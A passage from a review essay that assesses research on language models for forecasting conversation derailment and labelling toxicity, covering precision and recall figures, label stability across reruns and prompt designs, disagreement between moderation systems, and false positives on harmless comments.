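| Derailed threads caught | 83 (65%) | 137 (86%) |
| False alarms | 26 (3.7%) | 8 (3.9%) |
| Precision | 76% | 94% |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

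The December method has much higher precision than the March method but almost the same false positive rate. Precision rose largely because 43% of the threads in the December data had derailed, compared with 15% in March. If the March method had kept its recall and false positive rate on the December mix of threads, its F1 would have been 0.77, so class balance explains about a third of the increase from 0.70 to 0.90.

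The rest came from higher recall. The new prompt may have raised recall, but the model, the threshold and the choice of threads also changed. In December, the team also counted some elaborately polite objections as signs of derailment, such as those beginning "I'm terribly sorry, but".

In practice, derailments are much rarer than in either dataset. If 2% of threads derailed, the December method would catch about 172 of the 200 derailments in 10,000 threads. It would also flag about 379 of the other 9,800 threads, so only 31% of its alerts would be right. The 2% is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a fairly quarrelsome project. When the team sampled 723 threads posted shortly before or after known toxic ones in the same projects, 27 (3.7%) were toxic, and some of those probably became toxic without warning.

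Eight false alarms are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well, and results on an independent dataset suggest it could be higher. On 308 older GitHub threads, 65 of them toxic, Qwen reached an F1 of 0.80, with 75% precision and 85% recall. These figures imply 18 false alarms among the 243 non-toxic threads, or 7.4%, about twice the earlier rate. With that recall and false-alarm rate, only 19% of alerts would be correct if 2% of threads derailed.

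The independent test is still more trustworthy. Imran and colleagues studied the tones and triggers in their own derailed threads, wrote the prompt to look for them, and then tested it on the same threads. They did not use the independent threads to write the prompt.

### Does the summary explain the high scores?

Neither GitHub study reports how well the same model performs when it reads the full thread instead of a summary and gives a probability. Without that comparison, the studies can show which summary prompt works better but not whether a summary is needed. Running the forecasting prompt on the transcripts would have answered this with little extra work.

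CRAFT is the only method in either comparison that takes transcripts as input, and it is a weak baseline here. Its best F1 in the December study was 0.58, lower than the 0.61 that flagging every thread would have scored.

The comparison between summary prompts also depends on the threshold. Imran and colleagues tried four thresholds on the test threads and highlighted the best. Qwen's F1 with the least-to-most prompt was 0.90 at a threshold of 0.3, but a researcher who had chosen 0.5 in advance would have got only 0.64 from the same summaries, with recall down to 48%.

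This choice of thresholds may have lowered the scores of Hua and colleagues' prompt. With Qwen, it scored 0.75 at a threshold of 0.3, with 98% precision and 60% recall. At 0.1, recall rose to 100% but precision fell to 44%. A threshold in between might have given a better balance, but the study did not test one. With Llama-3.3-70B, the advantage of the least-to-most prompt almost disappears when each prompt is scored at its best threshold (0.852 and 0.850).

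On the independent threads, Qwen's best threshold was again 0.3, so it reached an F1 of 0.80 without a new threshold. Llama's best threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.5, and keeping 0.3 would have lowered its F1 from 0.78 to 0.74.

The way the team selected and cut the threads probably made forecasting easier too. In the March dataset, a thread counts as derailed only if an uncivil comment comes before the first toxic one. The December dataset uses a slightly broader rule, but bitter frustration and impatience were still the most common tones at the points of derailment. A model could therefore do well partly by detecting incivility already present in the thread. In one December example, the summary includes a user's threat to stop contributing and block people, made before the first comment the team labelled toxic.

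The recall figures exclude threads that turned toxic without warning, which made up 75 of the 202 toxic threads in March and 34 of the 198 in December. Excluding them makes sense for studying early signs of toxicity, but a moderator would want to know about these threads too. If the method missed all of them, recall would fall from 65% to 41% in March and from 86% to 71% in December.

Derailed threads also stop just before the first toxic comment, while the other threads apparently run to their natural end, so a final comment such as "Thanks, that fixed it" would reveal the outcome. Hua and colleagues avoided much of this problem by removing the last three comments from both calm and derailed discussions.

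### Which instructions mattered

To find out which parts of the summary prompt helped, Imran and colleagues removed one step at a time and ran Qwen again at a threshold of 0.3. The published precision and recall imply the following counts for the 159 derailed and 207 other threads:

| Step removed | Derailed threads caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 137 | 8 | 0.90 |
| Participants' intentions | 126 | 5 | 0.87 |
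| Rhetorical tactics | 128 | 8 | 0.87 |
| Changes in tone | 123 | 14 | 0.83 |
| Triggers of tension | 125 | 13 | 0.84 |

Without the step on intentions, the model caught fewer derailments but also raised fewer false alarms. A stricter threshold would have had the same effect, so the step may have made the model more likely to predict derailment without making it better at distinguishing threads that derail from those that don't. Removing tone or triggers increased both missed derailments and false alarms, which changing the threshold cannot do. Only these two removals had a statistically significant effect. A shorter prompt that asks only about tone and triggers might therefore work nearly as well, but the team did not test one.

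Definitions did not seem to help with summaries. The March prompt defined several triggers, tones and tactics. Imran and colleagues tried definitions again while developing the December prompt, but left them out because the summaries became wordy and inconsistent. This is consistent with the evidence that detailed rules help with labelling, because a label has to match a particular standard, while a summary only has to preserve what the next step needs.

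### What gets lost in the summary

The model can't correct a bad summary when forecasting, because it no longer sees the comments. In one December thread, someone made a sarcastic remark about the quality of an image. The summary described the tone as "critical but not confrontational", and the model failed to predict the derailment. In another, people calmly disagreed about the rules of a game, but the summary described the exchange as confrontational and the model wrongly predicted that it would derail.

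In 20 of the 44 derailments that the March method missed, the model overlooked or underestimated a hostile tone. Eight misses involved long, complicated threads, and in four a civil comment followed the uncivil one. Of the 22 misses in December, ten involved subtle signs such as frustration and three involved sarcasm or other nuances of tone. Only three misses and three false alarms came from a poor forecast based on an accurate summary.

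Five of the 26 false alarms in March occurred because the last comment announced that someone, often a bot, had closed or locked the thread, and the model treated this as a sign of conflict. Removing automatic notices before summarising would be a simple fix.

Summarising therefore moves the difficult judgements about tone to an earlier step, where a mistake is harder to notice unless someone compares the summary with the thread. A moderator who reads only the summary would probably make the same mistake as the model. Giving the forecaster both the summary and the last few comments might help, but neither study tried this.

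*Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026) uses gpt-oss-120b to identify speech acts (what people do with their words, such as asking, accusing or apologising) as an intermediate step, instead of summarising the discussion. The prompt includes an instruction to look for reasons why the literal and intended meanings may differ, including figurative language and covert aggression. The GitHub summaries often lost these signals.

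### Forecasting from the transcript

Newer models can forecast derailment from transcripts without being trained for the task, but they predict it far too often. In *Can LLMs Be Efficient Predictors of Conversational Derailment?*, Olpadkar, Bajaj and Barrett (2025) showed several models each discussion one comment at a time and asked after every comment whether the discussion would derail. They tried prompts with and without examples and chain-of-thought, and reported the best combination for each model. The false positive rates below follow from the published precision and recall, since half the discussions derailed.

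| Model and data | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Wikipedia | 64% | 86% | 0.73 | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Wikipedia | 58% | 93% | 0.72 | 68% |
| GPT-4o, Change My View | 59% | 89% | 0.71 | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Change My View | 60% | 89% | 0.72 | 60% |

Only Claude's result on Wikipedia is zero-shot. GPT-4o's prompt included 200 labelled examples for Wikipedia and 100 for Change My View, but it still flagged at least half of the discussions that stayed civil.

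Olpadkar and colleagues conclude that the best prompts match or beat specially trained models. Their F1 scores support this, but F1 is a lenient measure here, because predicting that every discussion will derail would score 0.67. Llama-3.1-8B got the same score on Change My View by predicting derailment for nearly every discussion, with a recall of 99% and an accuracy of 51%.

The models also gave earlier warnings than the trained systems, partly because they flagged so many discussions. A system that flagged every discussion at the first opportunity would give the longest warning. GPT-4o-mini gave the earliest warnings of the four commercial models, on average about five comments before derailment on Change My View, where it also had the lowest precision (54%).

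Asking the model after every comment causes more false alarms, because a single "yes" flags the whole discussion. If a model had an independent 10% chance of wrongly answering "yes" after each comment, it would flag 57% of calm discussions with eight comments (1 − 0.9⁸). The GitHub studies asked only once per thread, which is one reason their false positive rates can't be compared directly with these.

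The models also mistook intensity for hostility. GPT-4o wrongly flagged a forceful but civil argument between Wikipedia editors about whether screenshots could serve as evidence. It also wrongly predicted a personal attack in a discussion where editors used Wikipedia's formal warnings that someone "may be blocked", and it failed to flag a discussion that began politely and slowly deteriorated. A summary that tracked changes in tone might help with these errors, but it might equally describe the screenshot argument as heated and lead to the same error.

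The University of Tsukuba reports a similarly favourable result from *Zero-Shot Prediction of Conversational Derailment With Large Language Models* (2025), in which models not trained for the task were as accurate as one that was, and sometimes more accurate.

Prompting did worse when the task was to forecast the level of incivility. Yu, Arnold and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Forecasting Conversation Incivility*, collected 38,041 replies to hateful Reddit posts and scored the discussion that followed each reply:

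S = 0.75A − 0.15P − 0.10N

A represents offensive, hateful or abusive posts, P positive ones and N neutral ones, with repeated posts by one person counting for less. Trained classifiers sorted the posts into these categories, so the score S only approximates what people would consider uncivil. S agreed reasonably well with human annotators about which of two discussions was more uncivil (kappa 0.68). Discussions in the top quarter of scores counted as high incivility, those in the middle half as medium and those in the bottom quarter as low.

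GPT-4o had to predict the level of incivility in the discussion following a reply to a hateful post, given the reply with or without that post. Its weighted F1 was 0.37 to 0.38 zero-shot and 0.40 to 0.42 with a few examples. Always answering "medium" would have scored 0.35, while RoBERTa, a much smaller model, reached 0.51 after training on replies from the same collection. The task was unusual because 92% of the replies in the medium group had no follow-up discussion, so GPT-4o had to predict whether anyone would respond as well as how rude they would be. Training data are particularly useful for learning that kind of pattern.

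### Deciding when to raise the alarm

No one can tell in advance when a live discussion will turn toxic, or whether it will at all, so a forecasting system must either raise an alarm or wait for more evidence after every comment. The experiments with summaries avoid this problem by fixing the point at which the model makes its forecast. A live system would also have to update the summary as comments arrive, and each update would be another chance for a false alarm.

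*Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) compared nine volunteers with Gemma2 9B, the best model on the benchmark from *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025). The volunteers read discussions from Change My View one comment at a time and decided after each whether to raise an alarm. Gemma was trained on labelled discussions, so this isn't a zero-shot comparison. By the second round, the volunteers were about as accurate as the model. They raised false alarms on 15.6% of calm discussions, compared with the model's 36.2%, but caught 56% of derailments, fewer than the model.

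On average, the volunteers raised alarms when the model's estimated risk was 0.61, compared with 0.72 for the model's own alarms, so they weren't simply more cautious. They seemed better at recognising arguments that were about to cool down. The estimated risk fell immediately after only 24% of their alarms, against 61% of the model's.

Kim and colleagues tried to give the model some of this judgement. Whenever the estimated risk passes the threshold, a language model writes ten possible replies, and the forecaster re-estimates the risk after each one. If at least eight of the ten bring the risk back below the threshold, the system waits for the real next comment. Otherwise it raises the alarm. After the sarcastic "traffic genius" reply in the cycle lane thread, for instance, it would wait if at least eight of the simulated replies were jokes or explanations that lowered the risk enough,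 and raise the alarm if most were insults.

Using simulated replies to decide when to wait reduced the false positive rate on the full test set from 34.3% to 26.7%. Accuracy stayed at 70.9%, but recall fell from 76.1% to 68.4%. Averaging the risk over the simulated replies instead did not help. At these error rates, only about 5% of the system's alarms would be right if 2% of discussions derailed. The figure for the volunteers would be about 7%.

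## Will the same comment get the same label twice?

A comment will usually get the same label twice if nothing about the setup changes. Most recent models repeat nearly all their labels when a researcher reruns a prompt that asks a short yes-or-no question about tweets. They change more labels when the researcher rearranges the task, and different models often disagree about the same text.

If a model labels "That's a lazy argument and you obviously didn't open the report" as not toxic, a researcher can check the reliability of that label in four ways. Sending the same prompt again tests for randomness in the software. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning tests whether the label depends on the exact wording. Trying a newer version of the model tests whether anyone could repeat the study next year, and trying a different model tests whether the result depends on how one company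 defines rudeness.

None of these tests shows that the label is right. A program that flagged every comment with an odd number of letters would always give the same comment the same label, even though letter count has nothing to do with toxicity.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of labels that change. Suppose a model labels 1,000 comments twice and flags 80 each time, but ten comments lose their flag in the second run and ten others gain one. Only 2% of the labels changed, but one in eight of the comments flagged in the first run lost its flag.

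Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to three or more sets of labels. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the share of pairs of labels for the same comment that differ. Dₑ is the share that would differ if someone pooled all the labels and drew pairs at random. In the example, Dₒ is 0.02 and Dₑ is 2 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.147, so alpha is 0.86. If the model had flagged half the comments, Dₑ would be 0.5 and the same 20 changes would give an alpha of 0.96. As with kappa, an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Researchers commonly look for an alpha of at least 0.8.

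Alpha works with any number of runs and with missing labels, which is useful when a model sometimes refuses to answer. On a graded scale, it can also weight disagreements by size, so a comment rated 0 and then 1 for rudeness counts as a smaller disagreement than one rated 0 and then 3. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) treats each rerun, or each paraphrase of the prompt, as a separate rater and computes alpha across them.

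### Running the same prompt again

Two studies of reruns seem to contradict each other. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested moderation tools and general-purpose models on harmful requests to chatbots and harmful replies from them. They ran the content moderation tests five times and found almost no variation in accuracy. The standard deviation across runs was at most 0.74 percentage points for each of 45 combinations of system and dataset.

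In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found that models used as judges often gave conflicting judgments of the same item. In one test, three models judged whether summaries were factually consistent with news articles. Each model judged the same summaries three times with the same prompt and settings. Guessing would score 50% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones.

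| Model | Alpha over three runs | Balanced accuracy, one run | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Graded answers can't be the whole explanation, because this task had only two possible answers. More options may still reduce consistency. When the models had to choose the better of two chatbot conversations or call a tie, alpha fell to between 0.27 and 0.56, and even Qwen3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of cases. But that task was also different and probably harder, which could explain the drop.

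Sampling mostly affects borderline comments. At a temperature of 1, a comment with a 38% chance of a "Yes" will get different labels in two runs 47% of the time (2 × 0.38 × 0.62), compared with 2% of the time for a comment with a 1% chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier used sampling, while Waibl and colleagues set the temperature to 0 wherever the provider allowed it and deliberately left borderline cases out of their set of requests.

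The two studies also measured different things. Accuracy can stay the same while individual labels change, if as many labels become right as become wrong. DeepSeek's balanced accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points between runs, although its alpha was 0.63. Steady accuracy in *BELLS-O* is therefore weaker evidence of steady labels than it looks. The most accurate systems are an exception, because a system that is right 95% of the time in each of two runs can have changed at most 10% of its labels.

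The test closest to incivility falls between the two. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, with three runs at a temperature of 1. The median Fleiss' kappa between runs was 0.91, so labels can stay stable under sampling, even on a subjective question. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model tested, which averaged 0.46. In the summary task, too, the least accurate model was the least consistent. A model that is close to guessing gives the possible answers similar probabilities, so chance decides more of its labels.

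Haldar and Hockenmaier found that accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points when they switched sampling off. They conclude that this setting hurts accuracy, but the drop is no larger than the normal variation between runs. Their gain of 1.2 to 2.5 points from a majority vote over three runs is more convincing, though it takes three times as many model calls. For most labelling projects, a temperature of 0 seems a reasonable default, with a few reruns on a sample to find comments whose labels change.

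### Rewording the prompt or rearranging the task

*Structuring Semantic Embeddings for Principle Evaluation* (Shen, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of a prompt for each of three tasks, using Qwen3.6-27B. The prompts in the main test included labelled examples, so the evidence from it is few-shot.

| Task | Weighted F1, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Toxic or not | 0.911 to 0.918 |
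| Star rating of a review (five options) | 0.635 to 0.664 |
| Emotion (five options) | 0.568 to 0.679 |

Toxicity labels appear far less sensitive to prompt wording than emotion labels, but at least part of the difference comes from the measure, weighted F1. Only 20 of the 520 comments in the study's main test were toxic, and on such data weighted F1 mostly reflects how many harmless comments the model leaves unflagged. If the prompt versions were tested on a similar mix, a labeller that flagged nothing would have scored 0.943, higher than any of them.

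The score can stay stable even when the model flags a completely different set of comments. Suppose that with one prompt, the model catches ten of the 20 toxic comments and wrongly flags 40 harmless ones. With a second prompt, it catches the other ten and wrongly flags 40 different harmless comments. Both prompts have a weighted F1 of 0.92, but their labels differ on 100 of the 520 comments, and no comment is flagged under both. Real paraphrases won't differ this much, but measuring how much they differ requires comparing the labels themselves.

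*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) compares prompts by their pairwise agreement rate, which is how often two prompts lead to the same label. Prompts with the same meaning still produced different labels, especially on tasks that require interpretation, and a majority vote across prompts only partly solved the problem. Older models could be much more fragile. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) warned that changes in capitalisation or word order could sometimes reduce a model's accuracy from excellent to nearly random, and recommended testing several paraphrases of the prompt on part of the data.

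Reiter and colleagues kept the definitions and basic instructions the same and changed the layout of the task. They asked about offensive language and hate speech separately, or together in either order. They sent tweets one or six at a time, with or without asking for a confidence score. This made 12 designs, any of which a careful researcher might have chosen. The table gives average kappas for four of the seven models.

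| Model | Same design, rerun | Different designs | Human majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Llama 4's labels were the most consistent across reruns, but they agreed with people's labels less than GPT-5.4's did, so consistency alone would have been a poor basis for choosing between the two models.

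The same design also affected models differently, so no single correction works for all of them. Sending six tweets at a time lowered the share that Llama 3.1 8B labeled offensive by 20 percentage points but barely changed the share for GPT-5.4. Asking about offensive language first, in the same prompt, raised the share of tweets that Mistral Large 3 labeled as hate speech by about 12 points and lowered GPT-4o-mini's share by 5.5 points. Across all models and designs, the estimated share of hate speech in the same 3,000 tweets ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

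An ordinary margin of error leaves out the variation between runs, designs and models. For offensive language, the margin was ±1.5 points based on the number of tweets alone, but ±12.8 points once Reiter and colleagues added this variation. The larger margin is based on treating all seven models as equally good choices, including one that often contradicted itself, so it is probably too wide for someone using GPT-5.4. Human labels also shift with the design of the questionnaire. The spread between designs was 1.4 times as large for the models as for people on offensive language and 1.9 times on hate speech, although the models and people were not given the same designs.

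Reiter and colleagues argue that a model's stated confidence can't replace testing several designs, partly because asking for it changes the labels. Their figures suggest that stated confidence is still useful for finding comments with unstable labels. In about 93% of comparisons for GPT-5.4, a tweet whose label changed between designs had lower average confidence than one whose label stayed the same. Low confidence could therefore help a researcher choose which comments a person should check, though high confidence doesn't mean that people would agree with the label.

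### When the model changes

A new version of a model can change a study's result even if the prompt and the comments stay the same. Averaged over the 12 designs, GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8% of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6%. These models differ in size as well as age, but a research group could easily have switched from one to the other halfway through a project. If it had labelled tweets from 2024 with the older model and tweets from 2026 with the newer one, hate speech would have appeared to fall by about half.

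Researchers can avoid this by naming an exact version, but a hosted service can change in other ways, as when Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing it. Waibl and colleagues compared their results with a single run from about six months earlier. For 17 of the 22 systems with an earlier result, the detection rate on harmful requests was within two points of the old one. GPT-5.2's rate had dropped by 4.3 points, far more than it varied between reruns, and the team could not find out why. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, wrongly flagged 20.3% of harmless requests, up from 16.0%, most likely because its developer had updated it.

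The team's own software caused most of the other large differences. One system's detection rate rose by nine points mainly because the researchers had changed how they converted its replies into verdicts. An apparent change in a model may therefore come from the parser, so it is worth keeping the raw replies. Waibl and colleagues also point out that specifying an exact model version does not fix the software and hardware that run it. Researchers can avoid most of this uncertainty by using a downloaded model. With a hosted model, they can relabel the same few hundred comments before each new round of data collection and check whether the labels have changed.

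### Seven systems, identical sentences

The largest comparison of different systems, *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025), is about hate speech and uses more than 1.3 million sentences built from templates. A hostile sentence begins with "All" or "Some", names one of 125 groups and adds one of about 55 hateful phrases. Most also add an incitement, which ranges from a mild suggestion of exclusion to a specific call to harm people. The groups include races, religions, ideologies, social classes and people with particular interests, and some of the names are slurs. Each group appears in the same 7,668 hostile sentences, so any difference in scores between groups comes from the group's name.

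Four of the seven systems were general-purpose models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Two were the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral, hosted services that return scores for harmful content, and the last was Perspective. Fasching and Lelkes gave the general-purpose models a zero-shot prompt without a definition of hate speech to see how each model interpreted the term.

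Average scores for the hostile sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's endpoint. Scores were highest and varied least for sentences about sexual orientation, race and gender. They were lower and more variable for groups defined by education, class or interests. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2. The table shows average scores from six of the systems for two groups.

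| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.42 | 0.81 |

OpenAI's endpoint gave the lowest score for one group and the second-highest for the other. No single threshold could make its labels match those of the other systems for both groups. The choice of system could therefore change a study's conclusion about who suffers most from online hostility.

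The gap may not be a mistake, because most definitions of hate speech protect religion but not political outlook, and a system that follows such a definition should treat the two groups differently. Since the prompts gave no definition, the study can't separate disagreement about what hate speech is from disagreement about whether a sentence contains it. A written definition might have brought the general-purpose models' results closer together.

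The scores aren't on a common scale either. Fasching and Lelkes estimated each system's decision boundary, the score at which it has a 50% chance of flagging a sentence. The boundary was 0.40 for OpenAI's endpoint and 0.629 for Mistral's, so if both gave a sentence 0.6, OpenAI's would probably flag it and Mistral's probably wouldn't. Differences in average scores can therefore exaggerate or hide differences in decisions.

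Both endpoints used one boundary for every group, but the general-purpose models did not. Mistral Large's boundary was about 0.4 for sentences about Christians and "woke people", about 0.5 for sentences about Asians and above 0.6 for sentences with slurs against Black people. For Claude and GPT-4o, the boundary was effectively zero for some slurs, so they flagged nearly every sentence containing those slurs. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs, so its boundaries for those sentences are less certain. A researcher who wants one standard for all groups could collect numerical scores and apply a single threshold, but this would not remove differences in the scores themselves.

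For positive sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people", with slurs against Black people, Claude gave scores of 0.86 to 0.998 and OpenAI's endpoint gave 0.02 to 0.14. Claude seems to have treated the slur as hateful in itself, while OpenAI's endpoint seems to have relied on the sentence's positive meaning. Mistral's endpoint scored praise of white nationalists above 0.99, and OpenAI's scored it 0.02.

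The sentences are constructed and have none of the context, irony or spelling tricks of real comments, and the systems date from 2024 and early 2025. The study has no human labels, so it can show that the systems disagree but not which one is right. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the researchers will next compare the scores with people's perceptions.

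Models disagree less on real posts. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), six models labelled posts about US elections, and the average kappa between pairs of models was 0.62 for hate speech. For rudeness, the best evidence comes from *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), which compared models with Bluesky's moderation service and two of the researchers. The models agreed with Bluesky's service on 84% to 91% of posts, and the human moderators agreed with one another on 83% to 92%. Where all the human moderators agreed, the models identified 95% to 98% of the rude posts and correctly labelled 91% to 96% of the others as not rude. Much of the disagreement therefore concerned posts that people also disagreed about.

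Models can agree with one another and still be wrong, because they may share the same errors. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. Their kappas were 0.76 to 0.78 with one another, but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. Combining their labels gave a kappa of 0.57 with that consensus, no better than the best single model. Models that agree with one another can also agree with people. *Rating the Raters* (2026) had nine models rate comments on several graded scales, and for insult their alpha was 0.84, compared with 0.72 among people. The models also matched the median human rating closely, with an average weighted kappa of 0.87. Labelling the same comments with several models, as Yue and Vance did with news comments, can show where the choice of model matters, but finding out which model is right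 requires human labels.

### What a reproducible run records

Reiter and colleagues recommend reporting the model and its version, the prompt, the task structure, the number of texts per request, whether the prompt asks for confidence, the temperature and the date. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, by Törnberg and Chueri, reports nearly all of these details for about 13.8 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries.

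| Setting | What Törnberg and Chueri recorded |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Full text, with a scale from 0 (civil) to 3 (extremely uncivil), examples and ten decision rules |
| Model | GPT-4.1, snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 |
| Temperature | 0 |
| Batching | 50 tweets per request |
| Input | Original language, with links and hashtags, but no information on party or country |
| Date | 23 May 2026 |
| Parsing | Label read from a fixed format; malformed replies left out |

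The batch size matters as well as the snapshot. If sending six tweets at a time can shift the results, someone who repeated this study with one tweet per request might find a different share of uncivil tweets and wrongly attribute the difference to the model. The prompt also sets a consistent rule for borderline tweets, telling the model to choose the lower score when two seem plausible.

These records would let someone repeat the run only while OpenAI offers the snapshot. Törnberg and Chueri therefore published the tweet identifiers with their labels, so others can check the analysis without running any model. They also published 1,195 tweets labelled by people, on which others can test a replacement model. They trained a smaller, downloadable classifier on GPT-4.1's labels and repeated the analysis with it. The classifier was somewhat less accurate, but the analysis still showed that incivility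 had risen over time and was higher among populist parties. The link between weaker democracy and more severe incivility was no longer clear. That result depends more on the choice of labeller than the others do, and even an exact repeat of the GPT-4.1 run would not have revealed this.

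## Which comments do models misjudge?

Models often flag harmless comments that contain swear words or slurs, and often miss hostile comments that contain no rude words. Researchers tend to attribute both errors to models relying too much on surface cues, such as single words, the group a comment mentions or the writer's dialect, and too little on meaning. A few experiments test this explanation by changing only one cue. Most of the other evidence is consistent with it but doesn't test it, and some common errors don't fit it.

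### Harmless comments with and without offensive words

Researchers call the tendency to flag harmless comments over-sensitivity. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, measured it on 30,000 comments from Civil Comments that human raters had not considered toxic, so every flag in the table is a false positive. GPT-4o-mini sorted the comments by whether they contained an offensive word. GPT-4o then judged their toxicity, using either a yes/no answer or a scale from 1 to 5.

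| GPT-4o's prompt and threshold | Flagged, offensive word (1,381 comments) | Flagged, no offensive word (28,619 comments) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 674 (49%) | 1,589 (5.6%) |
| Rating of 3 or more | 1,043 (76%) | 4,351 (15%) |
| Rating of 4 or more | 241 (17%) | 261 (0.9%) |

With the yes-or-no prompt, a harmless comment was about nine times as likely to be flagged if it contained an offensive word. All eleven models in the study, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and small open models, made more errors on such comments. But fewer than 5% of the harmless comments contained an offensive word, so 70% of GPT-4o's false positives came from comments without one. In two other collections, that share was 42% and 26%.

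Some of these false positives are still rude. The raters labeled "Silence would suit you better" and "Can you read?" non-toxic, but GPT models classified both as toxic. Both comments dismiss a person, so they are uncivil under a definition based on tone. A researcher measuring incivility might consider the models right and the raters' toxicity labels too lenient.

GPT-4o wrongly flagged 2,263 comments with the yes-or-no prompt, but only 502 with the rating scale and a threshold of 4. This test contained only harmless comments, so it doesn't measure how many toxic ones the stricter threshold would have missed. Written exceptions can also help with swearing, as the experiments with Bluesky's policy showed.

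### Political topics and speakers

Wang and colleagues suspected that models associate certain topics with toxicity even when a comment contains no offensive words. They tested this on GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 8B, all from 2024 or earlier. They collected comments of fewer than ten words that a model had wrongly flagged, then asked the same model who had probably written each one and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo described someone in a heated online debate.

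A separate program then measured how close in meaning each topic, such as politics, was to the imagined situation and to the original comment. If the situation was closer to politics than the comment was, the model had added politics. The topic's index is the share of wrongly flagged comments where this happened minus the share where the opposite happened. If 70% moved towards politics and 30% away from it, the index would be 0.4. The team then subtracted the same index for comments the model had correctly passed. If the second index were 0.1, the difference of 0.3 would mean the model adds politics mainly to the comments it wrongly flags.

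The differences were among the largest for debate, conspiracy and politics, and mostly small for racial groups. But this doesn't show that the topic caused the flag. A short comment that sounds hostile suggests an argument, so the hostile tone could explain both the label and the imagined situation.

The team's second experiment is a better test of cause. They placed a short introduction, such as "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented:", before each of 5,000 harmless comments and left the comments unchanged. The table shows the false positive rates.

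| Topic and speaker in the introduction | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something, someone | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| Workplace, a colleague | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
| Politics, a politician | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| Politics, a Democrat | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| Politics, a Republican | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

The introduction changed some labels, but the effect was small. The largest increase, for GPT-3.5 Turbo with a Republican speaker, was 58 comments out of 5,000. The speaker seems to matter at least as much as the topic. GPT-4 Turbo's rate didn't rise when a Democrat was speaking about politics, and the Democratic and Republican introductions differ only in the party.

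Wang and colleagues conclude that more advanced models can have sharper biases, because GPT-4 Turbo added political topics most strongly in the first experiment. In the second experiment, however, its false positive rate changed the least in absolute terms. Some of the change may be reasonable, since "Stop confusing liberals with facts" is more of a jab if a Republican wrote it. Wang and colleagues did not test whether telling the models to ignore the speaker's politics would remove the effect.

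### Mentions of minority groups

Trained classifiers have often treated the name of a minority as a sign of hate. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that began "Gay people are awesome".

Current prompted models seem much better at this. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash on HateCheck, a public collection of short test sentences for hate speech detectors. HateCheck repeats 96 harmless sentences for each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. When the sentences were otherwise identical, false positive rates hardly differed between groups.

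Across the whole HateCheck collection, the models flagged harmless sentences about some groups more often than about others. Wang and Song traced most of this difference to reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. HateCheck dates from 2021, so the models may have seen its sentences in training, and results on new comments could be worse.

### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the targeted group use among themselves to express pride or closeness. A gay man who greets his friends with an old slur for gay men is being affectionate, but a stranger who shouts the same word at them is not, even though the text can be identical.

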